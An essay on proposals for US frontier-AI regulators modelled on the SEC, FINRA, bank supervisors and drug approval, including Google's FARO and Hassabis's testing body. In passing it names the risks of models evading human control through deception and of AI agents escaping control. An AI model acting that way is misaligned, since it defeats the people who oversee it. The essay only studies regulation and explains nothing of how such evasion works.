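# AI oversight agencies modelled on financial regulators: pre-release evaluation, enforcement and penalties

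## What financial regulators do and why they are proposed as a model for AI

Since 2023, legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed a public body that would examine the most capable AI models before release and punish developers that break its rules. Many of these plans are modelled on financial regulation. In the United States in 2026, the usual examples are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for stocks and bonds, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices stockbrokers under the SEC's authority. A plan to regulate AI "like finance" can mean several quite different things, because finance has many regulators. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) lists nine at the federal level, with overlapping jurisdictions and powers that range from licensing and rulemaking to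 closing down failed firms.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined a frontier model as a highly capable model, adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. The word "could" matters because many of the duties they proposed would apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that the definition was too loose for a statute, and each law or proposal defines the term differently.

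Release means making a model available outside the company, whether through a chatbot, a paid connection to other firms' software, or an open-weight release, which lets anyone download the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Use by the developer's own staff and systems is internal use. An open-weight release is very hard to undo because the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer can also lose control of a model's parameters without an open-weight release. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted them on several websites.

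Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities and unsafe behaviour, and checking how strong its safeguards are. The argument for doing this before release is that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and escape notice, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and that capabilities spread quickly from one developer to others. If a regulator waits for harm before acting, a fine may punish the developer but leave the dangerous model in circulation.

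### Four kinds of financial overseer

The SEC's main concern is honesty towards investors. Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, after the crash of 1929, and created the agency a year later. Companies that offer securities to the public must tell the truth about their business, the securities and the risks. According to an introduction by the SEC (2021), five commissioners lead the agency, no more than three from the same party. Its staff check whether companies' filings meet disclosure requirements, and examine brokers, investment advisers and the industry's own regulatory bodies. The agency can bring civil charges and work with the Justice Department on criminal cases. It can also bar people from serving as directors or officers of public companies, and revoke a company's registration, which effectively ends public trading in its shares.

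FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO): a private body, funded by an industry, that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency. Brokers and dealers generally must join it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *Who regulates banking and financial services in your jurisdiction*. Like a public regulator, FINRA writes rules, examines firms, watches trading, investigates suspected violations and brings disciplinary cases, according to its *How We Operate*. It also runs the qualification exams for securities professionals and a free public database of brokers' records. Since membership is compulsory, expulsion shuts a firm out of the business. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules. It can also delete them or add its own, as Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. A member that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and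 then to a federal court.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors who check companies' accounts. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and the SEC oversees it. According to PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, inspectors visit a firm every year if it audits more than 100 companies that issue securities, and otherwise at least once every three years. They select audits partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. They then read the auditors' working papers and interview the people who did the work. An inspection covers only a sample, and a fault in an audit does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts are wrong. In an investigation, the PCAOB can demand documents and take sworn testimony. Its penalties range from censure and fines to limits on a firm's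 right to audit public companies. The PCAOB is relevant to AI because many plans rely on outside specialists to test models, and somebody would have to check those specialists' work.

Among financial regulators, bank supervisors have the closest ongoing contact with the companies they oversee. Three federal agencies share the supervision of banks' financial soundness: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). They conduct a full on-site examination of each bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for some smaller banks, according to *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators* (Perkins, 2020). The OCC also assigns staff to work full time at the biggest and most complex banks, and it periodically rotates the examiner in charge to keep that person objective, according to its handbook for examiners, *Large Bank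 Supervision* (2018).

Examiners' findings mostly stay private. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes confidential ratings and written notices, known as "matters requiring attention", in which examiners tell a bank's management and directors what is wrong and what a satisfactory state would be. At the end of 2025 the eight largest US banking groups had 121 such notices outstanding, about 15 each. Supervisors can lower a bank's rating or begin enforcement if they judge a problem serious enough. The further steps, according to the Cleveland Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, are a memorandum in which the directors agree to specific changes, then formal measures such as cease-and-desist orders and fines. Resident examiners, whom the OCC introduced in the 1990s, work closely with the banks, and critics have long accused them of capture, meaning that a regulator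 comes to serve the companies it regulates, as American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks* recounts.

### From a licensing agency to a FINRA for AI

The first prominent American proposals were for licensing. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. That September two members of the subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a legislative framework. The framework, which Congress did not enact, called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models and audit those that applied.

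In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out a range of options for regulating AI. They thought the mildest, in which companies would certify themselves against voluntary standards, was unlikely to be enough. A stronger option was a supervisory authority with legal powers to request information, investigate on site, require audits and impose fines. They suggested that this authority could name developers that broke the rules, as financial authorities in the United States and Europe do when they publish their decisions against people who manipulate markets. For the worst cases, they pointed to the SEC's power to exclude people and companies from the market.

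Licensing was at the strict end, and most of their parallels for it came from outside finance. They cited aircraft, power generation and medicines, as well as banking. They wrote that supervisory enforcement "penalizes non-compliance after the fact", whereas a licence comes first. They considered licences for training a model as well as for releasing it, because thieves can steal a model before release and a company can use it internally with significant consequences. But they thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that it might burden the developers of 2023 out of proportion to the risk. They declined to say which agency, new or existing, should do the work.

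That last question has dominated the debate in 2026. In April, Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had worked at the White House budget office, proposed an SRO for frontier AI under federal supervision. Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body of the same kind. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-style regulator reporting to the SEC.

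Some company leaders chose models outside finance. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compared three proposals that summer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from its first day. Hassabis's body would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition for entering the market. Altman had replaced his proposal for a licensing agency with one for an international forum, led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release.

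Thomas prefers a body like FINRA to a new agency. He argues that Congress has turned to supervised industry bodies where technology moves faster than government can follow, such as in futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Such a body can charge the industry for its costs and pay what good AI engineers earn, which he puts at roughly $1 million a year. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedoms, but says it never has. His argument therefore depends more on the habits of Congress than on AI, and would be much weaker if Congress made an exception.

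Politics probably helped too. The Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" (the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines before sale). Yet it intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to new models, and Axios reported that officials privately admitted a wholly hands-off approach was untenable. An industry body under federal supervision offers a compromise between those positions. Critics say the rules could entrench the large developers they are supposed to restrain, because those companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not.

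### The position in December 2026

In early December 2026 the United States still had no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. It did not lack bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in mid-September that members had introduced dozens in the two chambers, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. The main safety bills differ even on which department should be in charge, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) makes plain:

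- The broadest, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, including whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It would place responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department and override state laws on AI development for three years.
- A bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for advanced AI, covering among other things the risk of losing control of a model.
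- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

Another draft, from Senate negotiators, would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The FINRA idea has so far made more progress among companies and inside the executive branch than in these bills, the first three of which rely on ordinary government departments.

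None of these proposals had the votes to pass in September. President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but doubted it would gain much support.

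After the November midterm elections, Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for independent testing and opposes overriding state law if the federal standard is weak. Her party will have more say over which bills reach the floor. But Trump keeps his veto, which Congress can override only with two-thirds of each chamber, so a strict statute would still need either his consent or many Republican votes.

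Until then, federal oversight rests largely on a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to top models. A June 2026 executive order called for this framework. The binding rules come from the states. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

### Buyers and bystanders

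The SEC, FINRA and the PCAOB mainly protect investors, who have chosen to take part. Someone who buys a share after reading an honest account of the company accepts the risk of losing the purchase price. Disclosure does little to protect people outside the sale. If a criminal uses an AI model to make a pathogen or disable a hospital's computers, most of the victims will never have used the model, and disclosure to its customers would not have let those victims refuse the risk.

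Banking offers a nearer precedent. Perkins observes that federal examiners visit banks to see whether they are well managed, which they do not generally do for other companies. They do so largely to protect people who are not the bank's customers. A bank must return deposits at short notice while its borrowers repay slowly, so it can fail suddenly, and the failure of one large bank can threaten the whole financial system and the wider economy. Deposit insurance and emergency lending reduce the damage, but they expose taxpayers to losses and can tempt banks to take more risk. Supervision exists partly to limit that risk. The parallel with AI is imperfect because a government can repay lost deposits but not restore lost lives. The question is therefore which of the financial regulators' powers suit a product whose worst harms would fall on people who never bought it, not simply whether AI needs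 its own SEC.

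## Disclosure review and approval: two ways to check a product before sale

In a disclosure review, SEC staff check a company's disclosures for false statements and for missing facts that would matter to a reasonable investor's decision. They do not approve the investment, and they leave buyers to judge whether the shares are worth the price. Under an approval rule, a company may not sell its product until a regulator has judged it acceptable, as with new medicines and new types of aircraft. An AI regulator that copied only the SEC's treatment of share offerings would have no grounds to keep a dangerous model off the market if the developer had described it honestly.

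### How a share offering becomes lawful

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went through the whole process in 2026. On 1 June it confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC (Anthropic, 2026). The Securities Act of 1933 requires this statement before a company sells shares to the public. Its main part is the prospectus, which is written for buyers. Anthropic filed the statement publicly on 26 October, but nobody could sell the shares until the statement became "effective".

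SEC staff choose which filings to review and how closely. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), they may read the whole document, only the financial statements, or only the passages on a particular issue. Many reviews end without comments. In the rest, staff send the company written comments, which can ask for more information or for changes to the text. The company answers each comment by letter and amends the filing where necessary. Its answers may prompt further comments, and it can ask more senior officials to reconsider any comment. Once it has resolved all the comments, it asks the SEC to declare its registration statement effective.

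Section 8 of the Act itself sets a much faster timetable. A registration statement takes effect automatically on the twentieth day after filing, and an amendment normally restarts the count. The SEC can refuse to let a statement take effect if it is plainly incomplete or inaccurate in a material respect, but the SEC must give notice within ten days of the filing and offer a hearing within ten days of the notice.

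Twenty days is too short for several rounds of letters, so companies give up the deadline in advance. They include a "delaying amendment", a standard paragraph on the cover page that postpones effectiveness until the SEC has reviewed the filing, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *SEC Shutdown*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes one. In ordinary times, companies wait for the staff even though the statute does not require it, presumably because few banks would want to sell shares while the staff still has objections.

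During the federal government's shutdown in the autumn of 2025, companies filed more than 900 registration statements while most of the SEC's staff were away, according to Morrison (2025) in *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements*. Most of those planning share offerings kept the delaying paragraph and waited. But the law firm Cleary Gottlieb found 132 filings that used the automatic 20-day route instead, as Lynn (2025) reports in *Government Shutdown Registration Statements*. During the 34-day shutdown of 2018–19, the firm had found only 23, none of which, to its knowledge, took effect. Even with most of its staff away, the SEC might have been able to issue stop orders, according to Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown*.

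A stop order in securities law is narrower than the orders in most AI proposals, which would keep a dangerous product off the market. The SEC can issue one at any time, after notice and a chance for a hearing, if a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact. To investigate, its officers can demand books and papers and question people under oath, and obstructing them is a separate ground for the order. The order suspends the statement's effect until the company corrects the text. The company can then resume selling the same shares, however risky they are.

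Congress also made it unlawful to present any of this as an endorsement. Under the U.S. Code's section on *Unlawful representations*, the fact that a statement is in effect does not mean that the SEC has found it accurate or judged the merits of the shares. Anthropic's cover page warned buyers that no regulator had approved or disapproved the offering and that claiming otherwise was a crime. The SEC declared the statement effective on 18 November, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share the same day. By the close of the offering two days later, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic.

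### What the SEC did not ask about Anthropic's models

The SEC will not publish its letters to Anthropic until at least 20 business days after the statement took effect, which means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The staff may well have asked about AI safety, because a weak account of a serious risk can mislead investors, but their task was to judge whether the description was adequate. The process did not require anyone to test whether a Claude model could help build a weapon or whether its safeguards worked, or to decide whether Anthropic should be selling it. The models were already on sale while the SEC reviewed the share offering, and the agency's decision did not affect those sales.

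The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing, according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. It covers catastrophic risk, lost jobs and AI agents that escape control. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic presented each of these harms as a risk to itself. He wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the risks to everyone else.

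Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the company had played down the danger because the filing only briefly mentioned existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Both criticisms can be right, since a long list of harms may still contain little about the worst of them. Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic's core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if that plan failed. The main risk for a shareholder is that a competitor succeeds first, but a safety regulator would also need to know what could happen if Anthropic succeeded.

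The SEC is unlikely to demand Chakravorti's second document. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets* (July 2026), the agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, defended a proposal to scrap its climate disclosure rules. He thought the rules exceeded the agency's authority and did not focus on what is material. "The SEC is a disclosure regulator, not a merit regulator," he said. On that view, the agency could require companies to describe AI's harm to outsiders only as far as that harm mattered to investors.

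### Merit review in the states

American states once went much further than the SEC by using merit review, in which a state official decides whether an offering is good enough to sell to the state's residents. California's first securities law, in 1913, required a finding that a company's business plan was not "unfair, unjust, or inequitable", according to *Regulation of Securities Offerings In California* (Brockmeyer, 2020). From 1917 a company needed a permit before issuing any security, and securities issued without one were void. Brockmeyer, a retired securities lawyer, observes that officials look harder at an offering when they must make a positive finding than when it takes effect unless somebody stops it.

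In the best-known refusal, Massachusetts barred the public from buying into Apple's first share offering in December 1980. The state did not allow companies to offer shares at more than 20 times their earnings per share, and Apple's price was about 90 times, according to Fast Company Middle East. Apple did not apply in Illinois, Texas and four other states with strict regulators. Ohio approved the offering after close scrutiny. One Massachusetts official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the state should have barred the biotechnology company Genentech as well. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the episode in *If we had it to do over again* as proof that regulators cannot pick winners. Atkins made the same point years before he became chairman, asking what would have happened if federal officials had been able to impose such a judgement on the whole country. Marginal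 Revolution's *When is a new financial product “too risky”?* (2010) quotes the passage.

Apple is a poor basis for judging merit review in general, since people remember it for having succeeded. A fair test would also count the companies that failed after a state had barred its residents from buying their shares, and neither Atkins nor the institute offers such a count. The case does show how crude a merit standard can be, because a price-to-earnings ratio is of little use in judging a young company that expects to grow fast. In 1996 Congress took most of this power away from the states, and the U.S. Code now bars them from imposing merit conditions on the main nationally traded securities. Brockmeyer concluded that California should drop or limit what remained of its merit review and put more effort into fighting fraud.

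The complaint that officials were overruling willing buyers is strong in Apple's case, because Massachusetts protected its residents from a loss they had chosen to risk. The complaint is much weaker against a regulator that blocks an AI model to protect bystanders.

### Approval of drugs and aircraft

In 1937 an American drug company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody tested it for toxicity until patients began to die. It contained a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval regulation for AI. The next year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

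The 1938 law had a default much like the one in the Securities Act. The FDA had 60 days to refuse a drug, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after thalidomide, which the FDA's Frances Kelsey had refused, caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States. The agency now had 180 days, and companies had to run clinical trials to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also needed the FDA's explicit approval, so since then a drug has stayed off the market if the agency has not reached a decision.

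The two systems therefore put the burden of proof on opposite sides. To stop a share offering, the SEC has to identify something false or missing. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and works, so the FDA does not approve the drug if the evidence is inconclusive. SEC staff work mainly from documents, while the FDA relies on experiments that test the product itself.

Aircraft makers also carry the burden of proof. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of aircraft rather than each plane. It sets the requirements, and the manufacturer must show that the design meets each one. The manufacturer cannot put the type into commercial service until the FAA certifies it, however long that takes. *Certified Safe* calls the process remarkably successful, counting only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the time of writing, with more than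 ten million flights a year. That record also depends on pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control.

### An honest developer with a dangerous model

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide someone with no biology training through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer reports this accurately in a public filing and announces that it will release the model anyway.

Officials with the SEC's powers over share offerings could ask the developer to display the finding more prominently, explain how it ran the tests and correct anything misleading. After that they would have to let the developer proceed, because a stop order requires a falsehood or an omission and this filing would contain neither. The filing might even do harm, because anyone looking for such help could learn from it which model to use, a danger with no parallel when a company publishes its debts.

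Under an approval rule, the same finding would count against the developer, which would have to persuade the regulator that the model was acceptable despite its own test results. The regulator could refuse approval, or allow release only with safeguards the developer had shown to be effective. The result would still depend on the standard for approval. The FDA approves drugs with severe side effects when the benefit to patients is great enough, and an AI regulator with a loose enough standard could approve a dangerous model because it was useful.

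Approval also works better when a company doesn't know its product's risks. A company that has never looked for serious dangers can truthfully say it knows of none. A disclosure law can partly solve this problem by requiring companies to run specified tests and publish the results, but somebody still needs the power to act on a bad result.

### Can disclosure protect people outside the sale?

The argument against relying on disclosure alone has three steps:

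1. Disclosure protects people who can read it and refuse the deal.
2. The gravest harms from AI would fall on third parties, who are not part of any deal.
3. So disclosure alone does not protect them.

The conclusion does not quite follow without a stronger first premise, that disclosure protects *only* those who can read it and refuse the product. A defender of disclosure can accept that most victims would be outsiders and reply that others, such as courts, insurers, customers and lawmakers, will read the disclosure and act for them.

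The premise about third parties is hard to dispute for an epidemic or an attack on a power grid. Smaller harms to outsiders have already happened. Chakravorti's research group, working with Oxfam, has compiled a register of 103 AI risks. Its cases include people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and workers in Kenya who were traumatised by labelling toxic content. Because the group set out to document such harms, the register shows that they occur but not how common they are. Customers and shareholders could also die in an epidemic, which gives them a selfish but weak reason to refuse a dangerous product. A customer who refuses loses the use of the model and is still exposed as long as other people buy it.

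Liability is the most direct reply. A developer that has published a warning would struggle to convince a court that it did not know of the danger, so the prospect of paying damages may lead it to fix the problem or hold the model back. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Fear of litigation could also make companies more guarded in what they publish. Victims would have to show that a particular model had contributed to the harm, which may be impossible after an epidemic. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so once damages exceed that amount, additional deaths do not increase its owners' financial losses. COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, many times what investors paid for Anthropic's new shares.

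An insurer, unlike a court, can act before anyone is hurt. If developers had to carry insurance, insurers would have a reason to read the disclosures closely, charge more for risky models and refuse to cover the worst. In effect, they would be granting or withholding approval with their own money at stake. But insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and there is no record of epidemics started with a model's help. They also have little reason to worry about damage above a policy's limit. Unless the law required insurance, the developer of the most dangerous model could go without it.

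Reputation works best when customers can see the harm, know who caused it and can buy elsewhere. It is less reliable when a product is valuable to its users but mainly endangers others. Anthropic's share offering gives some indication of how investors respond to disclosed risks. The company described catastrophic risk at length, and investors still bought every share on offer, including an extra 147 million that the banks had an option to sell. Perhaps they would have paid more without the warnings, and they may also have thought Anthropic safer than its rivals.

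The reply from informed lawmakers seems to me the strongest of the four, because lawmakers can protect people who have no contract with the company and cannot sue it.

 

Lawmakers can learn from published warnings where a law is needed, and officials can sometimes use powers they already have, as the Trump administration did when it restricted or delayed access to new models in the summer of 2026. But legislation is slow. Many in Congress already favoured a drug safety law before 1937, but Congress passed one only after the sulfanilamide deaths. A developer could release the model in the pathogen example long before Congress had held a hearing. This reply also concedes much of the argument, because an official's power to block the product is what finally protects outsiders, and disclosure only helps the official use that power.

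All four replies are most convincing for harms that are moderate, slow and easy to trace, and least convincing for a sudden catastrophe, the case that matters most here. This does not mean that every frontier model needs approval, because a regulator could rely on disclosure for most purposes and have the power to block a release only for a short list of grave dangers.

### Carrying drug approval over to AI

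The AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied the FDA as a model for AI oversight, attributes the agency's power to its control over which products enter the market. A company cannot sell a new drug until it satisfies the FDA, whereas large technology companies can treat fines from agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission as a routine cost. The institute found no comparable approval requirement for AI. Some cloud services must pass a security certification before they can hold federal data, but that rule does not apply across the industry.

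Requiring approval before sale is harder for AI than for drugs. The FDA's authority begins when a company markets a drug, but an AI developer may use a system only internally, and many businesses adapt models that others have built. The institute notes that if the regulator covered every company that develops AI for internal use, it would have to treat Walmart as an AI company. An AI system's risks also depend heavily on where and how people use it, whereas the FDA approves a drug for stated uses.

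The institute also expects court challenges. Developers could argue that the First Amendment protects their decisions about what a model may produce. In 2024, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a developer refused approval could ask a court to interpret the law afresh. The institute advises Congress to expressly give a new agency the power to settle ambiguities in the law, though even that might not survive every challenge.

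*Certified Safe* is more optimistic. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so a regulator would have few products to examine, and developers build them in a fairly standard sequence of steps. Approval would also force companies to share what they know about their models. The report proposes adapting the FAA's process so that developers need permission once before training and again before release. The first permission is partly meant to guard against theft and unapproved internal use.

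The same report identifies serious obstacles. A developer might use a model without permission, and the amount of computing power used in training might be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The regulator would also need a complete list of what makes a model ready for release and reliable experiments to check each item. The report urges agencies and companies to start work on both before any approval law takes effect. Developers often replace their leading models within months, so a review as long as the FDA's 180 days could take up much of a model's commercial life.

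Drug approval also began with limited requirements. In 1938 Congress required only evidence of safety, and it did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. A basic toxicity test would have shown that the sulfanilamide mixture was poisonous. An AI regulator could likewise begin with the few dangers that evaluators know best how to test for, and add requirements as the tests improve.

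## Government agency, department office or supervised industry body

Any regulator needs staff to write rules and examine companies, money to pay them, and a higher authority that can reverse its decisions. American financial regulators take three main legal forms: a commission such as the SEC, an office inside a government department, and a supervised industry body such as FINRA. Most AI plans that copy FINRA do so because an industry body could pay engineers more and change its rules faster than the government usually does. But FINRA's legal position is less secure than a government agency's, and several brokerage firms are asking courts to declare its powers unconstitutional.

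### Three legal forms

The table uses the OCC, the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, as its example of an office inside a department.

| | Commission (SEC) | Department office (OCC) | Supervised industry body (FINRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | Five commissioners, by vote | The head of the office, under powers from Congress | The body itself, subject to the SEC's approval |
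| Who employs the examiners? | The federal government | The federal government | The private body |
| Who pays? | Congress sets the budget, and fees on securities trades offset it | The banks, through fees | Member firms, through fees |
| Who can overrule it? | Federal courts and Congress | Federal courts and Congress | The SEC, then federal courts |

The OCC has more freedom than most department offices, which depend on Congress for money and take orders from a cabinet secretary. CAISI, the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, is more like a typical department office. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not regulate companies.

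Commissions used to be harder for a president to control than departments. According to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026), every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. The choice between a commission and a department office therefore matters less than it did. Some politicians still want a government body. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place, and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, favours an office that could block a model's release.

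### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private Delaware corporation. Congress made membership in an industry body of this kind compulsory for brokerage firms only in 1983 (*FINRA Under Fire*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel). FINRA now has more than 3,200 member firms. Their fees fund a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

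FINRA's board has twelve public governors and ten industry governors. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must work for one or have done so recently. The SEC sets the requirements for the board's make-up, including the independent majority.

Minor or uncontroversial changes to FINRA's rules take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Substantial changes first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months.

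Disciplining a firm takes longer. FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and if they find a serious violation, its enforcement department brings a complaint, which a FINRA hearing panel decides. A firm that loses can appeal to another FINRA body, the National Adjudicatory Council. By statute, it can then appeal to the SEC and after that to a federal court of appeals, as a federal trial court explained in *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026).

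The case of Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City, shows how long this can take. FINRA filed a complaint against the firm in 2019. In March 2022 a hearing panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money, traded without authorisation and charged unfair prices, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. The panel barred the firm permanently and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and stop the violations. In April 2023, while Alpine's appeal was pending, FINRA accused the firm of breaking the order more than 35,000 times and tried to expel it through a faster procedure. Alpine challenged that procedure in court and partly won.

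Firms also complain about the quality of the SEC's review. Dochtor Kennedy, whose company represents brokers in similar disputes, called it "symbolic at best" in Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, saying that the SEC works from a record FINRA has compiled, with far fewer chances to present opposing evidence than a court would allow. Kennedy's clients have an interest in saying so, but the SEC does depend on FINRA to establish the facts. An agency supervising an AI industry body would depend on it in the same way if the body ran all the tests.

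### Google's FARO and Hassabis's standards body

In June 2026 Google proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO, that the industry would fund and a federal department would oversee. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) names the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible supervisors. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member of FARO. The board would include independent directors and industry representatives, and the staff would earn market salaries and could hold security clearances.

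FARO would begin by checking procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed it. The developer could respond to the auditor's findings before the report became final, and only FARO would receive the report. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest to FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Once FARO had adopted technical standards, independent auditors could examine the models themselves. Until then, a developer with an undemanding framework could easily pass its audit.

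Google's paper discusses penalties much less than audits. The bodies it lists as precedents also vary in authority. FINRA and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the electricity grid, write binding rules under federal supervision. But Google also lists the American Medical Association, which doctors need not join and which cannot revoke a doctor's licence.

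In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that, unlike FARO, would test models from the start. His paper, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would design the tests and carry them out with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. It would consult developers about the tests at first, but later it would write some in secret so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

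In the first phase, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, so a developer could submit a model much closer to release and still comply. The second phase would begin once the testing had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass before its developer could offer it in the US market. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. If the members decided, they could keep the scheme voluntary indefinitely. He allows for stronger action in an emergency, including a coordinated slowdown in development.

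Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX praised the proposal, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Such broad support among the companies makes the plan easier to enact, but they may support it partly because nothing would bind them in the first phase.

### The Bessent plan and the draft order

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing Bessent's plan for an AI regulator under the SEC when Bloomberg reported on it in July. Trump had not yet seen it, according to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Officials wanted to satisfy banks and other Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks, as well as AI companies frustrated by the government's improvised restrictions on new models. Both industries would help set the safety standards. Bloomberg did not report how the body would be funded, what tests it would require or what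 exactly the SEC would do.

Accounts differ on who would supervise the new regulator. In September Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote that the Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official. The plan may have changed over the summer, or the two accounts may describe different drafts. Neither option puts AI specialists in charge. The SEC has long supervised industry bodies, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He also thinks the Treasury is too far removed from the technology.

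In August the administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make the most advanced models. Two people who had seen a draft described it to The Information for its report *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which suggested that he was unlikely to sign the order soon.

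An executive order could not have created a full equivalent of FINRA, because Congress would have to make membership compulsory, give the body's rules legal force and exempt developers' cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Thomas suggests that a president could start by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The body they formed could draft testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could limit its AI purchases to companies that followed them. A company that did not need federal contracts could ignore the guidelines.

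### Thomas's design

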